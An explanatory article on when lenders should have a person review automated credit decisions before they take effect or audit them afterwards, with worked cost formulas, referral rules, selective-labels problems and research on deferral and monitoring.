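# Human review of automated lending decisions: when to pause a loan and when to audit it afterwards

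## How an automated credit decision is made and where a person can step in

An automated credit decision is an approval or refusal of a loan that a lender's software reaches without an employee reading the application. Lenders have used statistical scores to sort applicants since the middle of the twentieth century, and for much of that time a loan officer considered the score alongside other information. In many consumer products, the software now gathers the data, estimates the risk, applies the lender's rules and sends the answer. A lender that wants human judgement in the process can have an employee check the application before the decision takes effect, while the applicant waits, or afterwards, when the money has gone out or the refusal has arrived. Reviewers catch different mistakes at these two points because they can change less as a loan moves from application to final repayment.

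### From application to repayment

Suppose a woman applies online for $8,000, repayable over three years, to buy a used car. She enters her income, her employer, her rent and the purpose of the loan. The lender's software checks her identity, fetches her file from a credit bureau (a company that records people's debts and repayments) and may, with her permission, read the transactions in her bank account. Many mistakes start at this stage, and every later step then relies on the wrong information. A bureau can merge the files of two people with similar names, and a program that reads payslips can record two weeks' pay as a month's.

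A scoring model then uses the data to estimate the probability that she will default, or fail to repay as agreed. Traditional scorecards add up points for each characteristic. Many newer models use gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI uses. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, came second with 10%. These shares cover all uses of AI in finance, so they give only a rough indication of which models lenders use for credit decisions.

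The software may reject an applicant under the lender's policy rules whatever her score, for instance because she recently went bankrupt or her debts are too large for her income. If she passes these rules, the software compares her estimated risk with a cutoff. In the simplest case, the lender sets the cutoff at the point where the expected profit is zero. Let *g* be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays, *l* the loss on one that defaults, and *p* the probability of default. The expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is positive as long as *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a profit of $1,000 and a loss of $5,000, the lender breaks even at a default probability of one in six, or about 17%. Actual cutoffs also reflect capital requirements, growth targets and how much risk the lender is willing to take.

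A person can first step in at this point, before a decision is made. Many lenders set a referral band, a range of scores or conditions that sends an application to an employee instead of having it decided automatically. The employee might ask the car buyer for a payslip or call her about a gap in her employment, and then follow the model's recommendation or depart from it (an override).

An approved applicant receives an offer, signs a contract and waits for the transfer. During that wait, an employee can still examine the case, for example to confirm an employer or look for signs of fraud. A refusal takes effect as soon as the notice reaches the applicant (in the United States an adverse action notice, for which the law requires reasons). A check between decision and payout therefore protects the lender against a bad loan but does nothing for someone the model has wrongly refused. To give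 that applicant the same protection, the lender would have to delay sending the refusal.

An applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. Review on request directs reviewers to the cases in which somebody objected, but it misses mistakes that nobody contests. An applicant who knows that her income was misread can point to the error, while one who never learns what went wrong, or who borrows elsewhere, does not request a review. Few people contest an approval, at least until they fall behind on the payments.

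The reasons given in the notice and the material available to a reviewer depend on what the lender can extract from its model. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI employed some explanation method. The most common, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks inputs by how much they matter to the model overall. It might show that income weighs heavily across all applicants, but not whether income led to a particular refusal. Shapley additive explanations, at 64%, can divide a single prediction into the contributions of its inputs, which is closer to what a reviewer of one file needs. Neither method shows whether the income figure itself was wrong.

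Repayment then runs for three years, during which two further kinds of review become possible. An auditor can reassess a sample of past decisions, including refusals. Analysts can also examine approval rates, defaults and complaints across the whole portfolio by month, product or group of applicants. If a data supplier changes the format of one field and approvals in one region fall by half, each refusal may look normal on its own, and the fault is visible only in the combined figures.

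Portfolio review seems less developed than the written policies around it. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), citing the latest edition of the British survey, published in October 2026, reports that 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) likewise notes that controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. These figures cover financial AI in general, and a lender may well watch its credit book more closely than its other systems because defaults cost it money.

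### The two timings and the "loop"

Review is synchronous when the transaction waits for a person to check the case before the decision takes effect. It is asynchronous when the decision takes effect at once and a person checks it later, either individually or as part of a sample. The five points of review divide between these two types as follows.

| Point of review | Timing | What the reviewer can still do |
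|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Synchronous | Ask for more evidence; approve or refuse |
| Between approval and payout | Synchronous, if the payout waits | Stop the transfer, as far as the contract allows |
| On the applicant's request | Asynchronous | Replace a refusal with an approval from that day on |
| In a later sample | Asynchronous | Correct records, compensate, repair the model for later applicants |
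| Across the portfolio | No single case waits | Stop or change the system if watching live; otherwise correct and compensate |

Writers on automation more often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop if she must act on each case before it can proceed, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene or stop it. Being in the loop corresponds only loosely to synchronous review, as does being on the loop to asynchronous review.

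A case always waits when a person is in the loop, but it can also wait when the person is only on the loop. Suppose a lender releases its payouts at four o'clock, and a fraud analyst goes through the day's list beforehand and pulls out anything suspicious. She is on the loop because the loans she leaves alone go through without her signature, yet her check is synchronous because the money has not moved. Referral bands complicate the vocabulary further, because a lender that refers one application in ten has a person in the loop only for that tenth. Its claim to have "a human in the loop" would be accurate for a small minority of its customers.

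The match between a live monitor and a later auditor is looser and matters more in practice. Neither makes an applicant wait. Suppose a software update at nine in the morning doubles the approval rate. A monitor who notices at eleven can switch the system off, which may be too late to recall some of the morning's loans but prevents bad loans in the afternoon. An auditor who finds the same fault in a sample three months later can correct the records, compensate customers and have the model repaired, but cannot prevent the decisions already made in those three months. The term "on the loop" describes the monitor, while the auditor is outside the loop because she opens a case only after the system has finished with it.

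The person on the loop also needs a way to stop the model. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the work and sell AI products to banks. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42% of the banks lacked defined "kill switches" for turning off models that cross preset limits, and only 19% monitored in real time for drift, the gradual loss of fit between a model and the population it scores. A bank without a defined switch may still be able to take a model offline by hand, but the person on the loop would have to improvise. The FCA found a similar weakness in some of the firms it examined, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Those firms had put AI tools into use before settling who governed them, and when risks emerged, staff had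 no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

### Right and wrong decisions, and who pays for them

A credit decision has four possible outcomes: a correct approval, a correct denial, a wrongful approval and a wrongful denial. A wrongful approval is a loan that the lender should have refused under its own criteria or the law, and a wrongful denial is the refusal of an applicant who should have received the loan.

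A wrongful approval first costs whoever holds the loan, which may be an investor who bought it rather than the lender that made it. The borrower can also be left with a debt she could not afford, late fees, a damaged credit record and perhaps a court judgment. Before payout, the lender can prevent most of this at little cost, although a signed contract may bind it. After payout, the car dealer has the money. The lender can then lower the instalments, waive interest or write off the balance, but it recovers only part of what it lent.

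A wrongful denial costs the lender a profit that never appears in its accounts. The applicant bears most of the harm, and how much depends on what she does next. She may find the same loan elsewhere within an hour, pay a much higher rate, or lose the car she needed to get to work, and then her job. The lender can easily reverse the denial on paper by approving the loan, but an approval three months late does not make up for the delay. By then she may have signed for a more expensive loan and no longer want the original one.

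Reviewers can also make false overrides, replacing a right decision with a wrong one, such as when they distrust a creditworthy applicant's explanation or are charmed by a weak applicant's. Adding a reviewer therefore helps only if the errors she removes outweigh the errors she adds. Counting overrides is not enough to tell whether they do, because the count includes both correct and false overrides.

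### What repayment records leave out

Those errors have to be identified before they can be weighed, but a lender can observe repayment only for loans it granted. Researchers call this gap "selective labels". The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and the lender's earlier decisions select which applicants have one.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 default, a rate of 5%. The lender's records don't show how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. If 100 would have, then using the profit and loss figures above, lending to the whole group would have lost $200,000, and refusing them as a group was sound. If only 20 would have, their default rate would also have been 5%, and the lender turned away 380 people who would have repaid and gave up $280,000 in profit.

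Even among granted loans, a default is an imperfect sign of error. If each of the 600 borrowers had a true default risk of 5%, the lender should expect 30 defaults even if all 600 approvals were right. A default becomes evidence of a mistake when the file contains something that should have stopped the loan, or when a whole group defaults far more often than the model predicted. Some wrongful approvals never lead to a default, for instance when a borrower keeps up the payments on an unaffordable loan by going without heating. Defaults therefore reveal only some bad approvals, and do so late and unreliably. The lender has no comparable evidence of wrongful denials, because a refused applicant has no payments to make or miss.

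Lenders can partly work around this gap in what they know about refused applicants. An auditor who reviews refused files can find denials that were wrong by the lender's own criteria, such as one based on a misread payslip, even without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. Bureau records may show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders, though on different terms. A lender can also approve a small random share of applicants below its cutoff, accepting extra defaults to learn how many would repay. All of these methods take deliberate effort, whereas a lender learns of missed payments automatically.

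Selective labels affect how well a lender can assess its reviewers as much as its models. If an employee overturns a refusal, the borrower's repayment record gives some evidence about her judgement. If she overturns an approval, no loan is made, so the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. A cautious reviewer can therefore block many good loans without those mistakes appearing in her record. Similarly, if the lender retrains its model only on past borrowers, the model's estimates for people unlike them are extrapolations, and the lender can't gather the evidence to check them while it keeps refusing those people.

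### How much lending is automated

No source gives a clear figure for how automated lending is as a whole. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous: they could make a range of decisions alone but were designed to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous ones, roughly as a referral band does. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

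The 2% cannot be read as the share of loans that go through without a person involved. The survey covers AI throughout finance, including cybersecurity and insurance, and only 11% of the uses it counted were in retail banking. It also counts each use once, however many decisions are involved, so a model that decides a million loan applications counts the same as one that sorts a back office's mail.

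The 2026 edition does not update these numbers, but it adds questions about AI agents, which are software that can carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey. DIGIT reports that 80% of those 105 firms used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, 22% required human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes. These percentages are shares of firms, whereas the 2024 figures were shares of uses, and Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions also changed. Firms outside the 9% may still approve loans without human involvement, because a conventional scoring model can do this without being called an agent.

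IT-Online reports that 299 of the 300 banks in the international FT Longitude survey used AI in credit and risk decisions, and that 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. A loan officer can use AI and still make the decision, so the first figure does not show how many banks have automated it. The second suggests that many banks do not think they make autonomous decisions at scale yet.

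Individual companies can be much further along in automating loans. Upstart, an American marketplace whose models more than 100 banks and credit unions use for personal, car and home loans, states that more than 90% of loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". The same sentence appears in its investor material of February 2026 and in the results that Upstart (2026) published in November, which put the quarter's volume at 574,089 loans worth $4.1 billion, or about $7,100 each. If the share held in that quarter, Upstart's staff were involved in fewer than 57,500 of them. The claim comes from the company's standard description of itself, and because it is limited to intervention "by Upstart", a partner bank's employees may have looked at some of the loans counted as automated. The figure also covers only loans that were made, so it does not show how many of the applicants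 refused by the software had a person look at their case.

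## What a pause costs and what it can prevent

Letting software decide nine loans in ten makes sense if pausing each one for human review would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. A lender can compare the two with simple algebra, although some of the quantities are hard to measure. In the simplest case, a single approved application, the lender can have a person check it before the money goes out, afterwards, or not at all.

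### The value of checking one file

The table lists the symbols, with invented values for a worked example. Here *p* is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, not the probability of default as in the cutoff formula.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the model's decision is wrong | 3% or 6% |
| *h* | Detection rate, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches | 0.5 |
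| *L* | Harm of an error | $4,000 |
| *r* | Share of *L* that a later correction recovers | 0.2 |
| *c* | Cost of the review | $40 |
| *d* | Cost of the delay | $15 |
| *f* | False-override rate, the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns | 0.04 |
| *F* | Harm of a false override | $500 |

The model is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer notices with probability *h*, so a pause prevents *phL* of harm on average. The lender pays *c* and *d* on every file. Where the model was right, the reviewer still overturns a share *f* of its decisions, at a harm of *F* each time. A pause therefore beats no review when

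*p·h·L > c + d + (1 − p)·f·F*

If the model is wrong on 3% of these files, the pause prevents $60 of harm per file and costs $74.40. At 6%, it prevents $120 and costs $73.80. The pause breaks even at an error rate of about 3.7%.

A later audit of the same file recovers only *r* of the harm, but nobody waits for it. Suppose the auditor does exactly as well as the earlier reviewer would have done, and her false overrides cost the same. The review cost and the false overrides then cancel out, and the pause is better when

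*p·h·(1 − r)·L > d*

With these numbers, pausing is better than auditing whenever the model is wrong on more than about 0.9% of files, but it is better than doing nothing only above 3.7%. A lender that compared pausing only with auditing would therefore pause far too often. At an error rate of 3%, for example, pausing is better than auditing, but doing nothing is better than either.

| Net gain per file | Model wrong on 3% | Model wrong on 6% |
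|---|---|---|
| Pause | −$14.40 | +$46.20 |
| Later audit of the same file | −$47.40 | −$34.80 |
| No review | $0 | $0 |

The assumption about false overrides favors the pause. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a good loan loses the lender a customer, but an auditor who wrongly rejects it three months later usually changes nothing, because the borrower already has the money. If late false overrides cost nothing, the pause beats the audit only when the error rate is above roughly 2.2%.

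### Poor reviewers and long queues

In the example, at an error rate of 6%, the reviewer catches three of the six wrong decisions in every hundred but also overturns nearly four of the ninety-four right ones. The pause therefore increases the lender's total mistakes, but it still saves money because each bad loan it stops would have cost eight times as much as each good loan it loses.

Suppose the reviewer decides every file afresh and is right with the same probability *a* whether or not the model was right. Her detection rate is then *a* and her false-override rate is 1 − *a*, so she reduces the number of errors only if *a* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means she must be more accurate than the model on the files she sees. The margin between helping and hurting can be narrow. In a simulated environmental case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), 92.7%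 of decisions were right without review. Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised this to 93.6%, while a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

The benefit of using reviewers also depended on the cost of a missed case. When that cost was set at 5 units, the policy that used reviewers had a slightly higher cost than full automation (0.275 against 0.268). At 10 units its cost was 19.2% lower than full automation's, and at 100 units it was 78.4% lower. These results rest on an assumption about how good the reviewers were, which the study recommends that organisations estimate from audited decisions. Even a lender that pauses loans therefore needs some later audits to find out whether the pauses save more than they cost.

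The cost of delay also depends on how many other files are waiting, so it is not a fixed $15. In the simplest model of a queue, where files arrive and reviews finish at random, a reviewer who can handle 50 files a day and receives 40 takes an average of a tenth of a day to finish each one, including the time it waits. If she receives 49, the average rises to a full day. Modestly widening the referral band can therefore multiply the wait for everyone in it.

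*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a study of how managers can compare service designs using human audits, simulated a queue of this kind. With one auditor and the lower of two arrival rates, auditing 40% of cases left an average of 1.3 audits pending, auditing 70% left 832, and auditing everything left 6,593. With a second auditor, auditing everything left 2.2. Those audits took place after the event, so the backlog only delayed a manager's conclusion. When a lender pauses loans, each pending review keeps an applicant waiting, and that applicant may borrow elsewhere. This makes it even more important to follow the study's advice to watch the backlog and adjust staff or priorities as it grows.

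### When the mistake is a refusal

For a refused application, *L* and *F* swap values. The error to catch is a wrongful denial, which costs the lender $500 in lost profit, and a false override is a wrongful approval, which costs $4,000.

If the model is wrong on 20% of the refusals that reach a reviewer and the other values stay the same, a pause prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 = $50 of harm per file, counting only the lender's money. It costs $40 for the review, $15 for the delay and $128 for false overrides, or $183 in all. The pause would save the lender money only if more than 52% of the refusals were wrong, so a lender that cares only about profit has little reason to double-check them.

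Counting the applicant's loss lowers the error rate at which a pause breaks even. If the woman who wanted $8,000 for a car borrows it elsewhere at 28% instead of 12%, she pays about $2,300 more in interest over three years. Including that raises *L* to $2,800, so the pause prevents $280 of harm per file and breaks even at an error rate of 13.8%. The break-even rate is lower still if she finds no loan and loses her job. Part of her extra interest is a transfer to the second lender, so society as a whole loses less than $2,300, but she still bears the full amount.

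An analysis that includes applicants' losses should include them on both sides of the comparison. In the first example, each time the reviewer wrongly overrode an approval, an applicant was wrongly denied a loan. Counting each of these errors at $2,800 instead of $500 raises the break-even point for pausing approvals from 3.7% to 7.9%, so the pause no longer pays at 6%. Adding the borrower's harm from an unaffordable loan to *L* would lower the break-even point again. These results depend at least as much on whose losses are included as on any plausible change in the cost of a review.

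### One-off and systematic errors

Each error discussed so far affects a single applicant, as when a credit bureau merges two people's files. A reviewer who reads the merged file may notice an address where the applicant has never lived. Pausing the loan lets her correct the mistake before it harms the applicant.

A systematic error recurs across many files and may look reasonable in each one. Suppose a model overstates the default risk of seasonal workers by three percentage points. A worker whose true risk is 15% then receives an estimate of 18%, which is above a 17% cutoff. No reviewer can tell 15% from 18% by reading an application, so she agrees with the model because the applicant's irregular income seems to fit the score.

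The fault can be detected only across many loans. Suppose the lender has approved 1,000 seasonal workers with an estimated default risk of 10%, and their true risk is 7%. It should see about 70 defaults instead of the predicted 100. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 20, so the gap is good evidence that the model is wrong. With only 50 such borrowers, the lender would see three or four defaults instead of five, too small a difference to show whether the model is wrong. A pause adds little here because the evidence does not exist until many loans have run for some time.

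Later review also prevents future errors, a benefit that the formula for a single file leaves out. Suppose the fault wrongly refuses 100 people a month, at a combined harm of $2,800 each, or $280,000 a month. An audit of 1,000 files at $40 each costs $40,000, so if it uncovers the fault, it pays for itself by bringing the repair forward by five days. Counting only the lender's own losses of $500 a refusal, it has to bring the repair forward by more than three weeks. The people already refused gain little from the audit unless the lender goes back to find them.

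Lenders may be able to find many of the applicants harmed by biased decisions even if they review only a small share of decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method for measuring bias in each decision made by software that screens job applicants. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest measured bias found 55% of the candidates the software had harmed, compared with 6% when decisions were selected at random or by group membership. It is uncertain whether lenders could match this, because the result comes from hiring and depends on measuring the bias correctly.

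Reviewers who check applications before the decision can also expose a pattern, for instance when they correct the same payslip error thirty times in a week. The lender learns of the pattern only if it records why reviewers overrode the model and somebody reads those records. Reviewers can find such patterns only among applications in the referral band.

### Prior regulation and later liability

Economists have studied an older version of this problem, in which the state can inspect risky conduct beforehand or make people pay for the harm they do. Donald Wittman compared prior regulation with later liability in 1977. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identified four considerations that decide between them: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and what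 each system costs to run.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) makes the clearest case for acting later. Suppose a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the long-run risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Verifying that the sprinklers are there costs $500. An authority that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under the negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire. An owner without sprinklers would face expected damages of $4,000, so the owner installs them. The risk of fire is then 1%, and the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

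Random inspection reduces the court's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. With a fine of $100,000, the authority must inspect 2% of restaurants to make a $2,000 sprinkler system worth buying, at an expected cost of $10 per restaurant. The court keeps an advantage because skipping the sprinklers raises an owner's chance of facing a check from 1% to 4%, whereas a random inspector is equally likely to visit owners who have sprinklers and owners who don't.

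Part of this applies to lenders. If 5% of loans default and a lender reviews only those, it spends an average of $2 per loan instead of $40. But the saving depends on harm being easy to notice, and a wrongful denial is not. Shavell allows for this problem, accepting that liability works badly when victims cannot prove what caused their harm or when the person who caused it cannot pay. For example, a restaurant with assets of $10,000 faces expected damages of only $400, so it does not buy the sprinklers.

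The larger difficulty is that the threat of later review cannot deter a scoring model in the way that the threat of a lawsuit leads the restaurant owner to install sprinklers. Later review can change the model's decisions only through people, such as the team that maintains it, a supplier whose contract includes penalties, or executives who fear a court. Cont (2001), in *On Monitoring Timing in Hierarchies*, modelled a similar difference inside organisations. A supervisor who reports before the work is done can change what the worker produces, while an auditor who reports afterwards can only trigger a punishment. In Cont's model, auditing worked better when punishment was strong and enforceable, and supervision worked better when punishment was weak, provided that the supervisor's information was accurate. This suggests that a lender with little leverage over the supplier of its model should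 lean towards checking decisions beforehand, but only if its reviewers are accurate.

An auditor knows more, because some repayments have arrived. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, studied a manager who can check an employee either during the work or after seeing the result. If she can commit to a plan, checking afterwards is never worse, since she could always ignore the extra information. If she cannot, she is tempted to check only after bad results, and she then needs stronger and more expensive incentives to keep the employee working. Lenders are similarly tempted, after a year of low defaults, to cut the budget for rereading files that seem to be in order, including all the refusals. Strausz deliberately left out the possibility that a check during the work could lead the employee to change course, but the chance to change a decision is the main reason for pausing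 a loan.

Two further arguments favour checking beforehand. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of an unpredictable judgment discourages useful activity, so setting standards in advance may be better for society. Erratic auditors might likewise discourage lending, because a team that expects blame for bad loans could protect itself by refusing more people. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* objects to the broad preference for later control because later control can have a prohibitive social cost, especially when firms with limited liability harm outsiders. Refused applicants are outsiders in this sense, because their losses do not appear in the lender's accounts.

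The theory allows a lender to use both pauses and audits. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is and must set one standard for everyone. Liability lets parties who know their own risks choose how much care to take, but they take too little if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Unless those problems are severe, it is best to combine regulation with liability, and the standard can be lower than under regulation alone. By analogy, a lender that audits seriously can use a narrower referral band. The analogy is loose because the lender writes its own standard and can fit it to each application.

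### Designs between a pause and an audit

A lender can also approve at once and hold the payout while a person checks the file. If the review finishes before the transfer would have gone out anyway, it adds no delay and *d* falls to zero. But false overrides become more harmful, because a woman whose approval is withdrawn after two days may already have agreed to buy the car. In the first example, saving the $15 justifies this design if the contract lets the lender withdraw an approval and if withdrawing a sound one does at most about $400 more harm than refusing her at the start.

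Pausing only denials protects refused applicants, whom holding a payout cannot help, and lets approvals go out immediately. Reviewers can then only overturn refusals, so they cannot catch bad loans and will sometimes approve one. Overturned refusals also provide a little of the repayment data missing because of selective labels, a benefit the formula leaves out.

An alternative to this design is a fast second look. The lender sends the refusal at once, has a person read the file the next day, and calls the applicant back if the model was wrong. Most applicants will not have signed elsewhere overnight, so *r* might be 0.9 instead of 0.2. With the applicant's loss included, pausing the refusal is then better than the next-day check only if more than about 11% of refusals are wrong. Much of the protection that a pause offers comes from reviewing the file quickly, which a lender can do without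 delaying the decision.

A lender can instead let the model decide automatically and pause every case when an alarm goes off, for example because approvals have doubled since the morning. If the model is wrong on 1% of files in normal times and 20% during a fault, then with the earlier values for approved loans, pausing loses $54.80 a file in normal times and gains $329 a file during a fault. The lender should therefore pause even if only one alarm in seven is real.

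The main weakness of a pause is staffing. A lender that decides 1,000 applications a day but has reviewers for only 100 will have 900 people waiting by the first evening. During a real fault, it can tolerate a large backlog, because the pause still saves money until the delay costs $344 per application. If the alarm is false, the lender bears the cost of the delay and gets no benefit. Switching to an older scorecard kept in reserve, or temporarily stopping lending in the affected product, may be more practical than having a few employees review every application.

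Before switching the model back on, the lender needs fresh evidence that the errors have stopped. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined a related rule, under which fraud-detection software may act alone only while recent audits show that its risk is within a limit. On Elliptic++, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions, with 20% of cases audited, the software could handle 75.3% of the work when audit results arrived immediately, but only 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late. Results arrive more slowly in lending than in fraud detection, because the first missed payment on a three-year loan may come months after approval. A lender that waited for default data before ending the pause would keep it in place for most of a year, so in practice it has to rely on what its reviewers find in the paused files.

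## How lenders choose which applications a person sees

Pausing an application saves money only if the model is wrong often enough on similar applications. In the first example above, the break-even error rate was about 3.7%. A lender whose model is wrong on 3% of all applications would lose money by pausing every one, but it could still gain by pausing a group in which the model is wrong 15% of the time. The lender therefore needs rules for selecting the applications in which a reviewer is likely to find a mistake.

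### What sends an application to a person

Software that sorts loan applications usually approves them, declines them, recommends approval or recommends refusal, according to *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Applications with a recommendation generally go to an employee. Most unsecured loans receive an automatic answer, while loans secured on a car or a house usually involve some manual work, such as checking the collateral's value.

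Some lenders refer applications with scores close to the cutoff to a human reviewer. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit card manual for its examiners, calls this range a "cut-off band". The text dates from March 2007, so it describes scorecards, but a lender can use the same kind of band with a newer model.

Lenders also refer large loans to a person, and bigger or riskier loans often need approval from someone more senior or a committee. A mistake on a large loan costs more, but the file may take little longer to read. If a wrongful approval costs $20,000 and a false override costs $2,500 (both five times the amounts in the first example), while the review and the delay still cost $55, the break-even error rate for a pause falls from 3.7% to about 1.5%.

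Lenders also send a person applications with missing or conflicting data. Suppose the woman who wants $8,000 for a car states an income of $5,200 a month, but her bank account shows deposits of $3,100. An employee can ask her about the difference. Two scores can also conflict, as when an applicant meets the cutoff for the lender's own score but not for the credit bureau's. The FDIC recommends tracking the loss rate for each combination of scores and adjusting the cutoffs, which lets the software decide many of these cases instead of sending them all to a person.

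The law may dictate how a lender checks an application for suspected fraud. When an American credit report carries a fraud alert, the lender generally has to verify the applicant's identity by specified methods before granting new credit. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the 2007 manual, explains that the lender is not allowed to refuse the applicant because of the alert alone.

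Unusual applicants are harder to detect. A nurse who has just moved from abroad may have a thin credit file, and the model's training data may include very few people like her. The model still produces a score, which may look just as certain as anyone else's. A lender can use separate software to measure how much each application differs from the training data and refer the most unusual ones to a person.

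A policy exception arises when a lender wants to approve a loan that breaks one of its rules, for example because the applicant's debts are slightly over the limit for her income. Both American supervisors treat either many exceptions or none as a warning sign. Many may mean that the lender is taking too much risk or that its rule is too strict, and none may mean that the rule is too vague to rule out any loan.

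Finally, a lender can pick some applications at random. Most of them will have been handled correctly, so this is an inefficient way to find mistakes, but it is the only trigger that doesn't depend on someone guessing where the mistakes are.

A trigger can also determine how an employee examines the case. *Out of Balance?* (2025) describes a lender to very small businesses that used a risk score to recommend either a video call or a face-to-face meeting. The paper uses a dataset of 20,734 applications and examines 2,601 of them more closely. Experienced loan evaluators followed the recommendation less often than inexperienced ones. The referral rule that staff apply may therefore differ from the written one.

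Once a file reaches a reviewer, she can override the model in two directions. A low-side override approves somebody below the cutoff, and a high-side override refuses somebody above it. The FDIC also sorts overrides by their reason:

- An informational override rests on a fact that the score did not include, such as a letter confirming a new job.
- A policy override follows a special rule for certain applications.
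- An intuitional override rests on the reviewer's judgement in place of the model's.

The reviewer has a clear advantage over the model only when she has information the model lacks. If she has the same data and merely judges it differently, the lender needs evidence that her judgment is more accurate.

### Chow's rule and the value of new information

In 1970, the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow set out a rule for when a machine should decline to answer. It refers a case when the expected cost of an automatic decision exceeds the cost of referral. The decision to pause a loan uses the same comparison, which here is made separately for each file.

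Let *q* be the model's estimate that the applicant will default, *l* the loss on a default and *g* the profit on a repaid loan. Approving her automatically has an expected cost of *ql*, because with probability *q* the approval is a mistake that costs *l*. Refusing her has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*g*. The software chooses the cheaper option. If a referral costs *R*, including the mistakes that the reviewer will still make, the lender should refer the case when both options cost more than *R*:

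*R/l < q < 1 − R/g*

Suppose a lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan. An automatic decision is most costly at the cutoff of 16.7% estimated risk, where approving and declining each have an expected cost of $833. If a referral costs $500 ($40 for the review, $15 for the delay and $445 for defaults and good customers that even a careful reviewer misjudges), the lender should refer everyone with an estimated risk between 10% and 50%.

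The upper end of this band looks too high. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 40%, refusal has an expected cost of $600, so under the rule her application goes to a reviewer. But to reverse the refusal, the reviewer would have to find something that lowers the estimate below 16.7%, and a payslip will rarely do that. The rule is wrong here because it is based on the reviewer's remaining mistakes costing the same $445 on every file. A lender could choose more accurately by estimating how often a review would change the decision and how much each change is worth.

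Approving an applicant earns the lender an expected $1,000 − $6,000*q*, where *q* is her estimated risk of default, and refusing her earns nothing. Suppose a phone call to her employer is equally likely to raise or lower *q* by five percentage points.

| Estimate before the call | Estimate after the call | Effect on the decision | Value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% or 15% | Approve either way | $0 |
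| 14% | 9% or 19% | Bad news turns approval into refusal | $70 |
| 16.7% | 11.7% or 21.7% | The call settles it | $150 |
| 19% | 14% or 24% | Good news turns refusal into approval | $80 |
| 25% | 20% or 30% | Refuse either way | $0 |

At 14%, for instance, approving without a call earns $160 on average. With the call, the lender earns $460 half the time and refuses the loan the other half, for an average of $230, so the call adds $70. If calling and waiting cost $55, referral is worth its cost only between about 13.5% and 19.8%, a much narrower band than Chow's rule gave.

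New information is most useful near the cutoff, where a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision. This assumes that the model's estimate is roughly right. If the software recorded the car buyer's two weeks' pay as a month's, it might estimate her risk at 35% when it is really 9%. That would put her far outside the band, and the software would refuse her without anyone seeing the payslip. The model's confidence would not help anyone find this mistake, because it is based on the same wrong number.

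The applications a lender doesn't refer for human review can contain most of a model's errors, even if each one is unlikely to be wrong. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and refers 800 to a reviewer. If the model is wrong on 15% of the referred applications and 2% of the other 9,200, it makes 120 errors in the first group and 184 in the second. A reviewer who catches half of the errors she sees would catch 60 of the 304, or about 20%.

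### Learning when to defer

A lender can catch some of its model's high-confidence errors by identifying the types of applicants its reviewers judge more accurately than the model does. Suppose the model often misses the second income of people with two part-time jobs. It is right on 90% of these applicants, and the reviewers are right on 97%. Among seasonal workers near the cutoff, the model is right 70% of the time and the reviewers 65%. A rule that compares the model's accuracy with the reviewers' would refer the applicants with two jobs to reviewers and leave the seasonal workers to the model. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would instead refer the seasonal workers, whom the reviewers judge less accurately than the model does.

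Learning to defer trains such a rule from past cases. During training, the computer counts an error whenever the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, or passes a case to a person who gets it wrong. The ideal rule defers a case when

*P(reviewer right | file) > P(model right | file)*

If some errors cost more than others, the lender can weight each error by its cost. It can also add the price of a review to the cost of the reviewer's errors.

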